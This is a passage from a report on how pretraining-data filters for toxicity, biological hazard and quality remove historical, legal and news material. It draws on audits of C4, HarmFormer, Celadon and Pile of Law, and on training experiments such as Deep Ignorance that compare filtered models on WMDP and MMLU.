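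The prompt worked far less well with other models. Given the same instructions, Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, found 23 percent of the toxic pages. As with Anthropic's prompted classifier, good instructions were not enough to make the filter effective.

GPT-4 Omni costs too much to run on billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels on 253,000 pages to train a small classifier, HarmFormer. These are its scores for finding toxic text:

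| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All toxic text | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The results that matter most for history are those on hate and violence, which the bottom row, the one a developer would be tempted to quote, doesn't show. In that category, 41 of every 100 pages that HarmFormer flagged were flagged wrongly, and it missed more than half of the pages it should have flagged. A developer who used it to clean a corpus on extremism would remove many news reports and leave in much of the propaganda.

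The classifier did considerably better on illegal activities than on hate. One plausible reason is that a guide to fraud usually gives instructions, which a criminologist's study of fraud usually lacks. No such marker separates hateful text from reports about it, since a report on a racist killing may quote the killer's manifesto at length.

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the distinction to replies that quote hate speech in order to oppose it. The paper traces the problem back to a 2018 study of errors in comment classifiers, in which one typical false positive was a person saying that they had deleted a hateful comment. Histories of persecution are full of such mentions, because a historian can't document Nazi propaganda without quoting some of it.

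HarmFormer's scores also depend on labels that are unreliable for reports. GPT-4 Omni labelled the pages in the test set, rather than the human specialists, and Mendu and colleagues say that the prompt also confuses reporting with toxicity. Some reports that HarmFormer correctly cleared may therefore have counted as errors, and some mistakes it shared with GPT-4 Omni may have counted as correct.

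The specialists' labels allow a more direct check of the prompt. The specialists marked 43 pages as toxic for hate and violence and 59 as topical. The prompt's precision on this harm was 0.73 and its recall 0.61, so it found about 26 of the toxic pages and wrongly flagged about 10 others. If all 10 were topical, the prompt wrongly flagged about one in six topical pages. Because the sample is small, the true rate for pages like these could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 percent.

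The prompt must mislabel topical pages as toxic less often on ordinary web pages than on the test pages. If it had labeled one in six topical pages toxic across FineWeb, it would have produced at least one toxic label for every five topical labels, but it produced about one for every twelve. The test pages were probably harder to classify than average.

### Old newspapers and books

Age makes the problem worse. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, ran a modern toxicity classifier on digitized books and newspapers, most of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among the texts it scored as extremely toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, were these:

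- A newspaper's account of a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor scored 0.99.
- A passage of dietary law from the Bible also scored 0.99. It contains no violence, and Arnett and colleagues suspect that the archaic language was to blame.
- A French text about inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. It was full of capital letters and of errors made by the software that had turned the scanned page into text.

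Another page discussed how to manage workers, advertised baking powder and announced a census. Arnett and colleagues attributed its high score to the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and to the word "army", which the page used only to say that there were more census takers than soldiers. They selected these examples from the highest scores, so the examples show what kinds of mistake the classifier makes but not how often.

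Word lists also fail on old text. In one newspaper collection, every use of one insult on the standard list of banned words referred to a female dog or some other animal.

Classifiers are trained on text from a particular period, but the meanings of words change. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, studied this with American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15 percent of their F1 when tested on text from a different period than their training text. Larger language models also tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. Franzese and colleagues worked around this by giving the model a word's dictionary definitions without the word itself or any dates.

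A result from another kind of filter suggests how large such errors can get. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the developers scored documents for scanning damage using a vocabulary drawn from the modern web. The score flagged 29 percent of a collection of readable classical Tamil texts. The developers noticed because they read samples before writing the filter, and they stopped using the score on classical texts. A hazard filter could likewise skip any type of source on which nobody has checked it.

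Arnett and colleagues instead built a classifier for old text. Llama 3.1 rated two million passages in nine languages on five kinds of harm, from 0 (none, or an objective mention) to 3 (open promotion of hatred or violence). The researchers trained a small model, Celadon, on about 640,000 of these passages. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the larger collection the passages came from, lists Celadon among its curation tools.

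| Kind of harm | Training passages scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 0.951 | 0.734 |
| Gender and sex | 92.7% | 0.955 | 0.714 |
| Religion | 87.8% | 0.931 | 0.729 |
| Disability | 97.9% | 0.985 | 0.697 |
| Violence | 63.8% | 0.799 | 0.745 |

(The paper gives all five sets of results the same caption, so the rows here follow the order in which it lists the harms.)

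Celadon's plain accuracy is highest on prejudice against disabled people and lowest on violence, but the reverse is true of its weighted accuracy. Nearly 98 percent of passages score 0 for disability, so if the test passages had a similar mix, a program that always answered 0 would be about 98 percent accurate without finding any prejudice. Celadon's 98.5 percent is barely better. Weighted accuracy gives the rare scores more influence. If it counts all four scores equally, always answering 0 gets 25 percent, compared with Celadon's 69.7 percent. On violence, more than a third of passages score above 0, so always answering 0 would give a plain accuracy of only about 64 percent, and Celadon's 79.9 percent is a much larger improvement.

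The weighted figures still show a good deal of error, and they measure agreement with Llama rather than with historians. People labelled only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose a model and refine its prompt. They found that Llama and the other models they tried were very sensitive to any description of a violent event. Even the human labels were not quite consistent with the scale. For example, the annotators scored testimony about a newborn found lying in a yard 1 for violence because it might upset readers, while noting that it was not toxic and did not promote violence.

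How Celadon's scores are used protects historical text more than the classifier's accuracy does. Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores, each of which can be at most 3, and treat a passage as seriously toxic only if the total reaches 7. Reaching 7 takes at least three kinds of harm, so a newspaper's account of a battle or a murder can't do so on violence alone. Passages that reach 7 go back to Llama for a closer look, and the researchers prefer warnings and rewriting to deletion.

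### Texts that are toxic and historical

The mistakes discussed so far involve confusing a report with the harm it describes, but some historical sources are both. One of the 15 passages that people labelled is a political column from a late nineteenth-century American newspaper. It covers a Black candidate's fight for a seat in Congress from Virginia and the posting of the army's only Black officer to Haiti. It also uses a racial slur and is contemptuous of both men. The annotators gave it a 3 for racial bias, the highest score.

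They were right, but the column is also evidence of how newspapers wrote about Black politicians after Reconstruction. The topical label doesn't fit it, because that label is for writing that describes harm without taking part in it. Better classifiers would not help here, since even a perfect one would flag the column every time. A developer who wanted to keep it would need a separate rule for historical sources.

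Modern text raises similar disputes. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students judged 500 web sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that at least one of four common pretraining filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them. The students agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. In 16 cases, they chose to keep a sentence because it gave first-person testimony.

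Human judges disagree so much that a developer's choice of filter settles many cases by default. *What Are They Filtering Out?* ran seven filters on the same web pages and counted the sentences naming particular people that each one removed. Of the sentences naming Western men, a list of sexual terms removed 2.3 percent and Perspective API removed 0.11 percent, a twentyfold difference. Two developers could both say they filtered their corpus for toxicity even if they removed very different parts of the record.

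## What filters have removed

Developers can measure how often a filter errs by testing it on labelled examples, but historians would rather know which documents it removed, and finding that out requires reading the deleted text. Developers rarely publish that text, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who rebuilt common filters and ran them on web pages.

### The pandemic and the biology filter

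O'Brien and colleagues published twelve of the documents that their biology filter removed from the annealing text, two chosen at random from each of six sources. Each document had matched the blocklist and then scored above the classifier's threshold.

| Source | The two deleted documents |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | A review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease; a study of patients with hepatitis B |
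| Web pages | A summary of research on lung transplants; a news story on oil prices during the Omicron wave |
| Wikipedia | The 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament; combination antibiotics |
| Technical question-and-answer sites | A question about sequencing single cells; a question about protecting software from being copied |
| Practice tasks for language models | A set of French translations, one of them on drought monitoring; a summarizing task built on a popular article about Ebola and other deadly viruses |
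| Science questions with answers | Proteins in prostate cancer; improving the antibiotic amoxicillin |

The basketball article reports that COVID-19 stopped the tournament after the first day of play. The oil story reports that Brent crude settled at $69.88 a barrel while traders worried that new lockdowns would cut demand. Neither explains how to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues write that web pages about the pandemic were a common source of false positives, such as nontechnical pages on its economic and social effects. They noticed much the same in Wikipedia.

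Twelve documents is a tiny sample, and not a proportionate one. Most of the deleted documents were scientific papers and web pages, but only four of the twelve came from those two sources. One of the two web pages was about the pandemic's economic effects, which proves that the filter deletes such pages. But with a sample of two, their true share of the deleted web pages could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The main corpus probably lost proportionally more of them, because its filter used only the blocklist, with no classifier to clear the harmless pages that the blocklist caught.

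A model trained on the remaining text will still learn about the pandemic, because so many pages describe it. It may miss facts that appear on only a few pages, such as what happened to one college tournament.

Filtering can also remove explanations of why events happened. A filter may delete a report that attributes a fall in oil prices to Omicron, while keeping one that never mentions the virus. A model trained on the remaining text could learn that oil fell sharply in November 2021 but learn little about why. The pandemic also affected nearly everything people did in 2020, so ordinary pages about that year's sports, schools and elections had reason to mention it. A filter triggered by words about viruses could therefore thin the record of the whole year, including events unrelated to medicine. Nobody has measured this, but an easy first test would be to run the filter on encyclopedia articles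 about the 2018 and 2020 sports seasons and compare how many it deletes from each.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the false positives among translation tasks, such as the French ones, occurred because they had trained the classifier only on English. If so, applying an English-trained filter to a multilingual corpus might damage the historical record more in other languages than in English.

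### One banned word per page

The best-documented deletions are from an older dataset, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus). It contains English web pages from an April 2019 crawl, and researchers used it to train early large models such as T5. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as users typed.

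Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built the corpus both with the list and without it, so the effect of the list is easy to calculate:

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Deleted | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

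The list deleted 7.6 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, because deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Long pages were probably deleted more often because they have more chances to contain a banned word, just as a long history or judgment has more chances to trigger the biology filter.

Dodge and colleagues then used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others consisted of pages on science and medicine, or on law and politics. Some of the other 69 percent may still have been harmful, since a hateful page about politics would be placed in a political group. But the list was meant to catch offensive language, and it also removed a great deal of other material.

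C4's filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, more so than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the deleted pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The deleted text included legislative debates on same-sex marriage, which are primary sources for a major legal change of the preceding twenty years. A model trained on C4 therefore had fewer of these debates to learn from.

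The list also removed 42 percent of pages that a program classed as African American English and 32 percent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for white-aligned English. The program had learned these dialects from tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the gap is still very wide. If it holds for interviews and oral histories, a filter like this one would delete more of what people in a riot or strike said than of what officials and reporters wrote about it. The remaining record would then be skewed even if every account in it were accurate.

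Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text at all. Developers have since turned more to classifiers, but they still use blocklists as a first step that takes little compute. The biology filter does this, though it requires two listed terms before it acts.

### Quality filters reach further

*What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and the corpora used to train them. It found eight ways of keeping harmful text out, and that developers have become less open about their filtering. C4's developers released both filtered and unfiltered versions. Many later reports describe filtering for harm in a sentence or two, and the ones on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 don't mention it.

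The paper therefore tested seven published filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, from an August 2024 crawl. A program found each mention of a person's name and looked up the person's gender and origin in a database. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions. The table gives the percentage that each filter removed. The paper's "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

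| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.11–0.3 | 0.13–0.9 | 0.11–0.3 | 0.11–0.7 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

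The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. Pornography accounts for some of this difference, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. The slur list removed far less, but what it removed is more worrying for a historian because its five most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", which are hard to avoid when writing about the history of slavery.

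The last two rows come from quality filters that were not designed to remove harmful content. Each learns to distinguish pages that resemble a trusted source from random web pages. One used Wikipedia as its source, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed between 11 and 45 percent of mentions, many times more than the harm filters did, and removed mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women. On these figures, women make up 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering, 21.2 percent after the C4 word list and 24.7 percent after the OpenWebText filter, so an audit of the word list alone would miss the larger change.

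The comparison understates how much harm filters remove in practice, because the paper applied them to single sentences, while the quality filters judged whole documents. A developer who deletes the entire page, as C4's developers did, also loses every other name on it. The difference between the two kinds of filter is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though quality filtering still removes a great deal. The pipeline described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) discarded 24 percent of documents for poor quality after removing everything not in English.

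Quality filters do not seem to single out violent or hateful text. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and about 90 percent of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged text made up a slightly larger share of the corpus afterward. Quality filters are therefore not the main threat to the record of atrocities as a subject.

Some quality filters even favor history. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, then measured how two widely used quality filters changed the proportions. Both filters increased the shares of history, politics, health, and science and technology. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result for one of these filters, a classifier that scores pages for educational value. It strongly favored a cluster of pages on history, culture and politics,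 and reduced one on business, finance and law.

Law does better under other rules. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of pages on which people and organizations describe themselves, found that an older set of quality rules would remove 19 percent of law firms' pages, compared with 47 percent of pages in a cluster about fashion. But a law firm's description of itself is very different from a trial judgment, and neither study counted judgments separately.

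A filter can increase history's share of a corpus and still change what kind of history remains. Wettig and colleagues tested this by building corpora with the same mix of topics and formats that each quality filter produced, but choosing the documents within each group at random. They then trained small models and measured their perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

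| Training corpus | Educational-value filter | DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Same topics and formats, random documents | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Documents the filter chose | 14.7 | 14.0 |

Most of the rise came from which documents the filter chose within a topic and format, and much less came from changing the proportions. Both filters also favored knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing over other formats. The DCLM filter was trained to favor text resembling a reference collection that consisted mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and survivors' diaries and trial transcripts don't much resemble those conversations. So a quality filter could plausibly give a model more text about a massacre but fewer accounts by people who were there, which would look like an improvement in an audit that counted pages by topic.

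Quality filtering may reshape the historical record more than harm filtering does. Quality filters apply to the whole corpus and change whose accounts of history it contains. Harm filters remove less, but they mostly remove material on subjects where testimony and evidence are often hard to replace.

### What readers would have kept

A count of deletions doesn't show whether the deleted text was worth keeping. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences flagged by pretraining filters and 91.3 percent of those flagged by three *guardrails*, which are models that screen users' questions to a finished chatbot and its answers. Both figures come from the same 500 sentences, which were chosen to include many disagreements, so neither figure is an error rate for the web.

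"Keep" also does not always mean that a sentence has value as a record. The students kept 22 sentences because removing them would make sex workers less visible, and one of these was an advertisement for call girls. Their other reasons, which matter more for this report, were practical information (76 sentences), a political viewpoint (54) and representation of a group (37). One sentence that the systems flagged but the students would have kept compares a character to the late activist Sylvia Rivera and uses a word for lesbians that is often an insult. A history of gay and transgender activism would contain many such sentences.

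The guardrails matter because a developer could easily reuse one to clean a training corpus. The paper tested them on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged as unsafe, 22.8 percent fell into its category for politically sensitive topics, which the older filters don't have. Replacing a crude word list with a modern guardrail might save some pages about sexuality but delete political history that the word list would have kept.

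### War, crime and whole websites

None of these audits sorts deleted text finely enough to count news reports of crimes, testimony about atrocities or research on terrorism. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It labelled the pages of more than 90 web crawls by subject, type of text, quality and toxicity. Most pages labelled "sensitive subjects", which covers topics such as war and protest, were news articles.

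This category had the third-highest share of high-quality pages, behind technical fields such as science and health. Its pages were also likely to be classed as toxic. Parmar and colleagues conclude that filtering for toxicity can remove well-written reporting. They did not delete the pages and count the loss, and their labels came from classifiers trained on a small set of examples, so the finding shows only that such pages are at risk of removal. Still, it agrees with what Mendu and colleagues found when they examined their own classifier's mistakes, and it covers far more text.

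The closest evidence for crime is the set of Swiss rulings in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. The researchers searched the rulings using a multilingual version of the word list that C4's makers used. They counted 648 matching passages but included only those longer than 1,000 characters, so C4's rule would probably delete more rulings than that count suggests. Of the 100 passages they ranked most severe, 89 dealt with sexual content or minors and 11 with physical violence.

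Some filters exclude a page because of its address or the website it belongs to, regardless of what the page itself says. The RefinedWeb pipeline begins with a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains and also scores each address for suspicious words. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking entire websites, including any on which the share of pages with banned expressions exceeded a low threshold. The developers chose to catch as much harmful text as possible, and they acknowledge that they also blocked many harmless sites.

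When a filter blocks whole sites, each mistake removes more text. A local newspaper that covers many sex crimes might cross the threshold, and the filter would then also remove everything else it published, from election results to reporting on the sarin attacks. It is unknown whether this has happened to any newspaper, but a developer could find out in an afternoon by checking the list of blocked sites against a directory of news sites and public archives.

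### Court records and the law's own rules

American court decisions show how a filter can get history backwards. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and government text and ran several toxicity classifiers on the decisions of the US Supreme Court. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, that four of them gave to one sentence from each of three cases:

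| Case and sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857): a free Black person descended from slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967): a description of the law that made interracial marriage a crime | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter* (1969): a remark that discrimination is not something the majority has to be shielded from | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

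All four classifiers scored a sentence from *Loving*, in which the Court quoted a racist law in order to strike it down, higher than one from *Dred Scott*, in which the Court denied citizenship to Black Americans. Each classifier therefore has a threshold that would delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the older decision's archaic wording helped lower its score. These are single sentences from long documents, and a filter might well flag another passage in *Dred Scott*. But the pattern also appears across civil rights cases, where the share of flagged sentences rose steeply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation and probably quoting the laws it overturned.

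A model trained on text that passed such a filter would be exposed to more of the law that imposed segregation than of the decisions that ended it.

The classifiers' scores also differed, most of all on the oldest cases, and depended heavily on how much text was scored at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores dropped by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of the drops were justified because the context showed that the court was only quoting, but other passages were still plainly toxic. A developer who scores sentences separately and one who scores whole paragraphs could therefore delete very different decisions with the same classifier and threshold.

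Professional codes in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid judges and lawyers to use slurs themselves. Judges may still write out a slur that appears in the evidence, and commonly do, because a ruling on harassment has to establish what the harasser said. Henderson and colleagues propose a similar minimum standard for training data, which would remove deliberate insults and keep quotations. They add that existing filters are too imprecise to apply this standard, and that a word list can't apply it at all. They also see a reason to filter more strictly for models that process only short stretches of text, because the quoted abuse may appear without the judge's words around it, though this reason is weaker for models that take longer inputs.

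Courts usually hide private details and publish the rest. Nearly every legal system that Henderson and colleagues examined conceals the identity of children, but their other rules differ. US federal courts name adult defendants but remove birth dates and account numbers, while German courts publish judgments with no identifying information. A model could learn what the courts decided from the German judgments, but it would need newspapers to learn who the cases involved.

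Hiding names can protect witnesses with little loss to the record. US courts generally let people who allege sexual assault appear under a pseudonym, which leaves their account of the crime intact. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model on immigration decisions to predict when the tribunal would replace an applicant's name with initials. The model did fairly well, with an F1 of about 0.80, and was more likely to predict initials when the text mentioned asylum or torture. For testimony about atrocities, a similar rule for hiding names would be much better than deleting the testimony.

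A filter has to suit the documents it is used on. Henderson and colleagues took a standard tool for removing personal details from medical records and ran it on government decisions about disability claims. The tool treats dates as protected information, and it found them in 99 percent of the decisions. Deleting every flagged document would have removed nearly all of the archive, and blanking out the dates would have left thousands of decisions that no one could put in chronological order.

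## Training experiments that removed dual-use knowledge

The most direct way to test what filtering stops a model from learning is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, then compare them. Reading the deleted text isn't enough, because the same facts may survive on other pages, or the model might not have learned them even from the original corpus. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that none of the companies reporting safety filters had given a precise measure of how filtering changed their models' abilities. Their own experiments and those of Chen and colleagues, published the same month, provide such measures. Neither team tested historical knowledge separately, so any conclusion about history must be inferred from general tests such as MMLU.

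### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from English web pages and the last 50 billion from an annealing mix, which was half web pages, 23 percent scientific papers, 17 percent practice tasks and 7 percent Wikipedia. Wikipedia was a separate source only in this mix, so filtering the mix may affect the models' understanding of history more than its small size suggests.

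| Model | Main corpus: filter and share removed | Annealing text: filter and share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter | Blocklist, 8.42% | Blocklist, 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Blocklist, 8.42% | Blocklist, then classifier, 4.96% |
| Extra-weak filter | Blocklist, then lenient classifier, 0.94% | Blocklist, then lenient classifier, 2.02% |

The percentages are shares of documents. The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, since it removed exactly the same part of the main corpus as the strong filter. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with an extra-weak filter, which removed less, but they left that model out of their main tests.

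To make up for the deleted text, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on part of the remaining text twice. If the deleted documents were of average length, about 42 billion tokens needed replacing, so roughly one in eleven remaining documents was repeated. Chen and colleagues drew from a larger pool so that both corpora had the same number of documents.

This makes the comparison fair as a test of filtering, but it doesn't restore the deleted historical material. If an event had 100 documents and the filter deleted 50, repetition would add about five readings of the remaining 50. If the filter deleted every document that stated a particular fact, repetition wouldn't bring that fact back. Subjects that the filter never touched get about 9 percent more readings than before. An average score can therefore stay level while the model learns less about the filtered subjects and more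 about the others.

### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. A model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, so they made two stricter versions. The "robust" version drops 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The "cloze" version, which has 1,076 questions, doesn't show the model the options and measures which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability.

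| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| WMDP biology, robust | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of language and common sense | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

A model that guessed would score 25 percent in each of the first four rows. The strongly filtered model does no better than guessing on the cloze version. When the models can see the answer options, both filtered models score about half as far above guessing as the unfiltered model does. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of this remaining advantage comes from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

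The researchers also tested whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They screened almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the blocklist, then trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on them. Both models gained about two points on the robust version of the test, and the difference between them hardly changed, so the filtered model does seem to lack the knowledge.

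To assess general knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues plotted MMLU results for high school and college biology separately from those for the 53 subjects outside biology and closely related fields. They found only minor effects on general abilities, with no apparent net loss outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP.

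The strongly filtered model did lose 1.71 points on MMLU overall, however, and probably not all of the loss was in biology. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the loss is about 240 of them. High school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics have about 720 questions between them. If the entire loss were in these four subjects, their combined score would have dropped by 33 points, which would put it below guessing unless it started above 58 percent. Medicine and nutrition are more likely than history to account for the rest, because they share more vocabulary with the blocklist, but the overall score doesn't show which subjects declined.

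Two more models help locate the loss. One had the two-step filter throughout and scored 43.91 percent on MMLU. The other had the two-step filter on the main corpus but only the blocklist on the annealing text, and scored 43.16 percent. So both models whose annealing text went through only the blocklist scored about 43.2 percent, and both whose annealing text also went through the classifier scored higher, whichever filter the main corpus had. A developer worried about history might benefit most from checking the annealing text, which is also much less work than checking the main corpus.

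These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. O'Brien and colleagues give the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.92 percent in one table and 45.70 in another. The extra multiple-choice training lowered that model's score by 2.13 points, more than the strong filter did. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the weakly filtered model beat the unfiltered one by seven points, and removing virology papers doesn't obviously explain that gain. Each filter was tested in only one training run, so it's unknown how much two identically trained models would have differed.

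### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut performance on WMDP by "33% relative". The accuracy of their medium-sized model fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, each give or take 0.4. They measure the fall against a model that only guesses:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was 33 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's. Measuring the loss relative to guessing is sensible for a multiple-choice test, since no filter can be expected to push a model below chance. But the relative figure makes the change sound larger than it is. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered one about 8. The percentage is also uncertain because it divides one small number by another. If the 0.4 is a standard error, the true relative loss could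 be from about 22 to 44 percent.

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46 percent of the lead over chance on the full set of WMDP biology questions, about 1.4 times Anthropic's figure. The absolute fall was 12.9 points, more than four times Anthropic's 2.9, because the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model answered more questions correctly than Anthropic's unfiltered model.

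A filter that has little effect on a model's WMDP score could still have a large effect on its knowledge of history. The score depends mostly on technical papers, so a filter could delete many reports about weapons without lowering it, and Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus they removed. Their model also started out knowing only 12 percent of the weapons-related answers, so it had probably learned few obscure facts about weapons programs and had little such history to lose.

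Chen and colleagues found no significant drop at their chosen filtering threshold on any of five tests of harmless capabilities: MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, code and prose. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. The prose test would miss most damage to historical understanding, although it looks like the best of the five for finding it because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary writing. If accounts of attacks and weapons made up 1 percent of the test prose, a serious 20 percent rise in perplexity on them would raise perplexity on the whole test by less than 0.2 percent. The model's score on Chen and colleagues' scale would fall from 1 to 0.998.

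The chemistry and biology results are more informative. Chen and colleagues included chemistry and biology questions because they are harmless but close to the target, and found that performance on them suffered most when the filter was too aggressive. Filters seem to wrongly remove the closest harmless material first. The history of chemical warfare is about as close to the target as school chemistry, at least in vocabulary, but neither experiment tested knowledge of it.

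### What an average over 53 subjects can hide

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a filtered model kept its knowledge of history and law, even though the benchmark covers both, because a large drop on one test can barely change the average. The high school US history test has about 200 questions. If a filtered model scored ten points lower on it, the model would miss 20 more of the roughly 13,300 questions outside biology, and the average would fall by 0.15 points. If it also scored ten points lower on the high school European and world history tests, the average would fall by less than half a point in total. The two published scores for the same unfiltered model differ by more than that.

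Publishing the scores by subject would help, but each subject is a small sample. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and doubling it gives a rough margin of error. Paired models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. If that happens on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). The table assumes an accuracy of 45 percent and a d of 30 percent, which is a guess.

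| MMLU test | Questions | Margin for one model's score | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | 121 | ±8.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| High school European history | 165 | ±7.6 | ±8.4 |
| High school US history | 204 | ±6.8 | ±7.5 |
| High school world history | 237 | ±6.3 | ±7.0 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | ±2.5 | ±2.7 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.8 | ±0.9 |

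If a filtered model answered 15 fewer US history questions correctly, the difference could still be due to chance. Only the professional law test has enough questions to reveal a loss of three or four points, but they mostly ask how legal rules apply to invented disputes. A model could do well on them without knowing any real judgments on terrorism or war crimes.

The content of the history tests is a bigger problem than their size. Most questions in the three high school history tests print an excerpt from a historical source and ask what it means or reflects. These questions partly test reading comprehension, which filtered models still have. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the abstract. A filtered model could therefore answer a question about an excerpt from a wartime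 speech even if it had learned nothing about the war.

When these tests require recall, they ask about facts that every textbook covers. Those facts appear in enough documents to survive heavy filtering, unlike thinly documented ones such as the name of the Matsumoto suspect. Multiple-choice questions also can't reveal whether a model's account of history is skewed or sanitized, because the examiner has already written the options and decided what matters.

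### History inside the hazard test

WMDP has the reverse problem, because it counts some historical knowledge as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues list bioweapons and bioterrorism as one of the six topics in its biology part. The answer options for the question about natural and deliberate epidemics mention unreliable data, distance in time and the polemical context of old reports. Historians consider these things when judging any source, and knowing about them doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But if a filtered model gets this question wrong, its lower score counts as an improvement in safety.

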